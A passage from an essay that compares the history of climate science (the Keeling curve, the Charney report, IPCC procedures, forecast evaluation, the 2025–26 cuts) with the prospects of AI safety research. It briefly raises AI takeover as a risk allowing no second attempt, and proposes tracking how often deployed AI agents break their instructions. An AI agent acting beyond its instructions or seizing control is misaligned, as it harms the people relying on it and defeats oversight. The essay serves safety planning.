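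| 1973 | The Mauna Loa observatory faced more cuts | An air-quality unit of NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, took it over |
| 1981 | The Reagan administration planned to end the Department of Energy's support | Al Gore, then a congressman, held a hearing that embarrassed the administration |
| 2013 | Federal grants shrank | Keeling's son Ralph appealed to the public on Twitter |

Most of these arguments were over barely $200,000 a year. Officials wanted to pay for discoveries and told Keeling they would not support "routine monitoring" indefinitely. At one point they required him to make two discoveries a year from his data. Yet the record is valuable because it is nearly unbroken. If Keeling had measured the air once a decade, critics could have blamed the rise in carbon dioxide on chance or on a change of instrument.

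Keeling kept going partly because his university gave him a permanent base and he could apply to several agencies. Scripps Institution of Oceanography considers the early 1980s the most dangerous time, because three agencies were working together to put all the measurements under NOAA's control. Lewars wants large AI safety funders to compare their assessments, but Keeling's experience suggests that this could leave a researcher they all turn down with nowhere else to apply.

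NOAA now measures carbon dioxide alongside Scripps, and Keeling argued that something so important deserved two records. But both programmes took their measurements on the same mountain, Mauna Loa. When it erupted in November 2022, lava cut the road and the power line, and both records stopped for weeks until the scientists moved to a neighbouring volcano. A safety institute with two donors who both own AI shares could similarly lose both sources of funding at once.

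AI evaluators could start a long-term record by giving each year's models the same tests. Models soon get nearly full marks on any one test, so evaluators would have to run each new test alongside the old one for a while to keep the results comparable. Critics would probably also dismiss the work as routine monitoring.

### The Charney report

In July 1979 nine scientists led by Jule Charney of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology met for five days to advise the White House. Their report, the National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), assessed only how well scientists could project the effect on the climate if carbon dioxide rose on a known schedule. It did not try to predict how much fuel people would burn.

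They estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the Earth's surface by about 3°C, with a probable error of 1.5°C either way. Scientists call this figure climate sensitivity. Each doubling adds roughly the same amount of warming, so

eventual warming = sensitivity × log₂(new concentration / old concentration)

Carbon dioxide has risen from about 280 parts per million before industrialisation to about 430 now, which is 0.62 of a doubling. With a sensitivity of 3°C, that gives about 1.9°C of eventual warming from carbon dioxide alone. Charney's range gives 0.9 to 2.8°C.

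The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, adopted the same range in 1990. Sousounis (2020) notes that the range stayed largely unchanged for 40 years. Throughout that time, the field worked with a central estimate that might have been wrong by half. In 2021 the IPCC narrowed its likely range to 2.5–4°C. The earlier uncertainty was tolerable because none of the models Charney's group examined predicted negligible warming, so even the low end called for some response. A wide range of AI timelines is harder to act on because it includes dates so late that an official could reasonably decide to wait.

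Charney's group also warned that the oceans might absorb enough heat to delay the warming by decades, so that by the time people noticed a change, much more would be unavoidable. Verner Suomi, who chaired the board overseeing the study, wrote that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late."

### Hansen's testimony and the 1990 law

In *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change* (1988), James Hansen, who ran a NASA research institute, told a Senate committee that he was 99% confident the recent warming was a real trend and not chance. He spoke during a summer of drought and heat, but he said that nobody could blame a particular drought on greenhouse gases. He estimated instead that Washington's chance of a hot summer would rise from 33% in 1950–1980 to 55–70% in the 1990s.

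His testimony made headlines around the world, and Columbia Magazine reports that within weeks members of Congress proposed bills to regulate carbon dioxide. Congress did not pass any such limit. The more lasting results of those years were institutions. Two United Nations agencies founded the IPCC later in 1988, and in 1990 Congress ordered the government to regularly assess climate change and its effects on the country. The U.S. Code's *Scientific assessment* (2021) requires a report at least every four years, with projections for the next 25 to 100 years.

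Presidents of both parties missed the deadline. Mother Jones reports that the Clinton administration did not produce a comprehensive report until 2000 and that the Bush administration then also fell behind. Because the law required the reports, environmental groups could sue, and in 2007 a federal judge ordered the government to comply. By the end of 2023 the government had published five assessments, instead of the eight that a strict four-year schedule would have produced.

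### How the IPCC reaches agreement

Hundreds of scientists volunteer to review published research for the IPCC, which does none of its own. Governments and other organisations nominate them, and an elected bureau of scientists selects from the nominees. According to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, outside experts comment on the first draft, then experts and governments comment on the second. Authors have to consider every comment, and the IPCC publishes the comments and replies. For the latest full assessment, 782 authors drew on 66,000 papers and dealt with almost 200,000 comments, according to *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas*.

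Government delegates then go through the summary for policymakers line by line, with the authors in the room. For a report on land, 195 governments had five days, and a sixth in reserve, to agree on about 40 pages, according to an author writing in ECO Magazine. In 2013 China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil objected to a passage on the carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide people can emit before warming passes a given level. *Changing climate change* reports that this passage was the last part of that summary to win approval. The scientists who wrote the passage had heard that it would cause trouble and had prepared the text accordingly.

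This procedure makes the findings difficult for governments to disown, because their own delegates accepted every sentence. It also makes the reports hard to read. *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, co-written by an IPCC chapter author, suggests that scientists may avoid clear statements after so many rounds of criticism.

To express uncertainty, the IPCC gives ordinary words fixed meanings. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "extremely likely" at least 95%. IPCC authors separately rate their confidence, from very low to very high, based on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. Because the meanings stay the same, readers can see how the IPCC's view of the human role in recent warming has changed.

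| Year of report | The IPCC's wording | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | The balance of evidence suggests a human influence | None given |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases are "likely" the main cause | At least 66% |
| 2007 | "Very likely" the main cause | At least 90% |
| 2013 | Human influence is "extremely likely" the main cause | At least 95% |
| 2021 | It is "unequivocal" that people have warmed the climate | Stated as fact |

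The IPCC uses "very likely" to mean a probability of at least 90%. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues found that readers took the phrase to mean a much lower probability, and that printing the numbers beside the words helped. AI forecasters who borrow the IPCC's scale should print both.

Full IPCC assessments take years to produce. The panel completed its six in 1990, 1995, 2001, 2007, 2014 and 2023, so the gaps between them have grown from five years to nine. If a similar panel had started its first assessment of AI just before the release of ChatGPT and taken six years, it would still be writing the draft. The International AI Safety Report comes out about once a year, partly because governments do not have to approve each line.

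Agreement by consensus also lets a few governments delay the rest. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that in October governments failed for the sixth meeting in a row to agree when the next IPCC reports should appear. Many want all three main reports ready for a United Nations review of climate progress that ends in late 2028, but others, including India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia, want some of them later. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four remaining options, which would finish the last report between September 2028 and July 2029. Governments had been arguing since early 2024, and the options still under discussion differed by only ten months.

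### How well old projections did

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections made from 1970 to 2001 with the warming observed by 2017. Ten matched it, four predicted too much warming, and three predicted too little.

A projection can fail because its physics is wrong or because people emit more or less than its makers assumed. To test the physics alone, Hausfather and colleagues used forcing, which is the change in the Earth's energy balance that emissions cause, in watts per square metre. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.7 watts, so

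warming per doubling = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

They calculated this for each projection and for the real climate, and this time 14 of the 17 matched. The correction also counted against one projection, from 1970, which had passed the ordinary test but failed this one. Its model was too sensitive but left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, and the two errors had partly cancelled in the ordinary test.

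Hansen's 1988 work shows how much correcting for forcing can matter. The scenario he considered most plausible overestimated later warming by about 54%. It also assumed forcing would grow 27% faster than it did, mainly because Hansen expected more methane and halocarbons, industrial gases used in products such as refrigerators. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves an error of about 21%, which is within the margin of uncertainty. Part of the difference in forcing arose because countries agreed to phase out many halocarbons to protect the ozone layer.

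AI forecasters could separate their assumptions in the same way. Suppose one predicts that a capability index will rise 30 points by 2030 if computing power grows a hundredfold, or 15 points for each tenfold increase. Investors then leave, computing power grows only tenfold, and the index rises 15 points. The index rose half as much as forecast by 2030, but the forecaster correctly predicted the gain from each tenfold increase in computing power.

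Conditional forecasting works only if other people can measure the condition. Climate modellers have an advantage over AI forecasters because carbon dioxide traps heat the same way in 2026 as it did in 1970. The gain from extra computing power depends on the methods of the day, and a new paradigm could suddenly change it. People who use conditional forecasts still have to guess the condition. A government planning sea walls in 1988 needed to know how warm it would get, whatever the cause.

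### Organised doubt and the stolen emails

From 1989, oil, coal and car companies funded a lobby group, the Global Climate Coalition, which argued that the science was too uncertain to justify limits on emissions. Its own technical advisers told it in 1995 that the basic science of the greenhouse effect was well established. In the late 1990s, similar shares of Republicans and Democrats told Gallup pollsters that the effects of warming had begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, compared with about four in ten Republicans. Nobody can say how much of that gap the lobbying caused, because voters also follow their own party's politicians.

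In November 2009, a few weeks before a climate summit in Copenhagen, someone stole more than 1,000 emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia and put them online. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* says the emails revealed that leading scientists had tried to minimise the influence of critical views. Several official inquiries found no fabricated data, though some criticised the researchers for resisting requests for information. Soon afterwards the IPCC had to admit a mistake in its 2007 report, which had said that the Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035, a date that was far too early.

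Researchers at Yale and George Mason universities surveyed Americans about climate change a year before the theft and again two months after it. The share who thought global warming was happening fell from 71% to 57%, and the share who trusted scientists on the subject fell from 83% to 74%. The team, led by Anthony Leiserowitz, concluded that the emails had contributed to both declines, mostly among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic views. They also listed other possible causes, including the recession, unusual weather and less news coverage. By late 2012, about 70% again thought warming was happening.

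The field recovered partly because the evidence did not depend on the few people the emails concerned. Other groups had their own temperature records, which agreed. The IPCC also changed its rules, and its published procedures (IPCC, 2018) include a protocol for dealing with possible errors. An AI forecast that depends on one company's confidential data would be much more vulnerable to a similar scandal.

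The timing is also relevant to Remmelt's hope that a crash would help campaigners. In June 2009, during the worst recession since the 1930s, the House of Representatives passed a bill to cap emissions, but the Senate never voted on it. Public concern about the climate fell while people were worried about their jobs. The comparison is imperfect because banks, not energy companies, caused that crash, but it suggests that it may be harder to get people to care about a distant danger during a recession.

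### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the nearly 400 volunteers who were writing the sixth national climate assessment. About two months later it took down the website that held the first five. The 1990 law requiring the assessments was still in force, and Congressional Research Service (2025) still described the research programme the law had created. But the law doesn't protect the authors' positions or guarantee a minimum budget, so an administration can delay the assessment, do it poorly or not do it at all until someone wins a lawsuit. Two scientific societies invited researchers to publish the work they had planned for the assessment in the societies' journals, which saved some of the science, though without the official standing of a national assessment.

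The administration also proposed closing NOAA's research office, which runs the government's carbon dioxide measurements. Ralph Keeling told the San Diego Reader's *Keepers of the curve* that his programme needed about $2 million of NOAA's roughly $6.5 billion budget. Congress kept the office open in its 2026 budget. Lavelle reports in *Global Scientists Anticipate Less Reliance on the US in Future Carbon Monitoring* that researchers abroad expect the United States to play a smaller part in carbon monitoring from now on. Keeling has also joined other scientists in seeking steadier support through a foundation that Revkin describes in *A Vital Challenge*.

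In January 2026 the administration announced that the United States, long one of the IPCC's largest contributors, would leave the panel. The October meeting ended without a budget and with what Carbon Brief calls a "serious funding crisis". On 4 December, with less than a month of funding left, governments agreed on a 2027 budget and postponed the dispute over dates until March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Robert Vautard, who helps lead the IPCC's work on physical science, called the IPCC's cheerful press release "misleading" and said the work would continue under very difficult conditions.

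The parts of climate science that lasted had the support of more than one government. Dozens of countries measure greenhouse gases, so no president can end the whole record. Nearly every government belongs to the IPCC, so when one leaves, the others have a reason to keep it going. The US National Climate Assessment had a stronger legal basis than either, but the executive branch of one government appointed its authors and could dismiss them. The International AI Safety Report similarly depends on one government, because Britain supplies its secretariat. Training staff in a second country to take over would be a cheap precaution.

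### What lasting did not achieve

Climate change has worsened even though climate science survived. Carbon dioxide in the air has risen from 313 parts per million in 1958 to about 430, and yearly emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60% higher than in 1990, when the IPCC published its first report. The field deserves some credit for treaties, for cheap solar power that governments subsidised because of its warnings, and for falling emissions in Europe. Emissions would probably be higher without it. But accurate forecasts and respected institutions did not by themselves restrain an industry that the whole economy depended on. If firms come to depend on AI as they do on oil, safety researchers should expect that forecasts and institutions alone will not restrain the AI industry either.

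Climate scientists could win the argument slowly and still do some good. Each extra tonne of carbon dioxide does a little more harm, so a policy adopted in 2020 instead of 2000 still prevents some of it. An AI takeover might allow no second attempt, in which case a respected safety panel that won the argument ten years afterwards would be useless.

People can also see climate harm accumulate. Keeling's curve goes up every year, and the public experiences the effects in hot summers, floods and fires. Surface warming has been less steady. Between 1998 and 2012 the Earth's surface warmed less than half as fast as it had since 1951, and critics said global warming had stopped. Scientists could answer that carbon dioxide was still rising and the oceans were still gaining heat. Then 2014, 2015 and 2016 each set a new temperature record.

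An AI stall could look much like those years, except that safety researchers would have no obvious equivalent of ocean heat to point to. To develop one, evaluators might track how many hospitals, banks and power companies let AI agents act without a person's approval, and how often those agents break their instructions. These figures could keep rising while benchmark scores stood still, and they would give the public a reason to stay interested. They would be less useful for judging the risk from a new paradigm, which might not show up in the data until it arrived.

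Climate science has survived doubt and attack, which supports Ord's advice to build institutions that can last through a long wait. But emissions have still risen, as the campaigners' view would suggest, since they believe research needs political pressure to restrain an industry.
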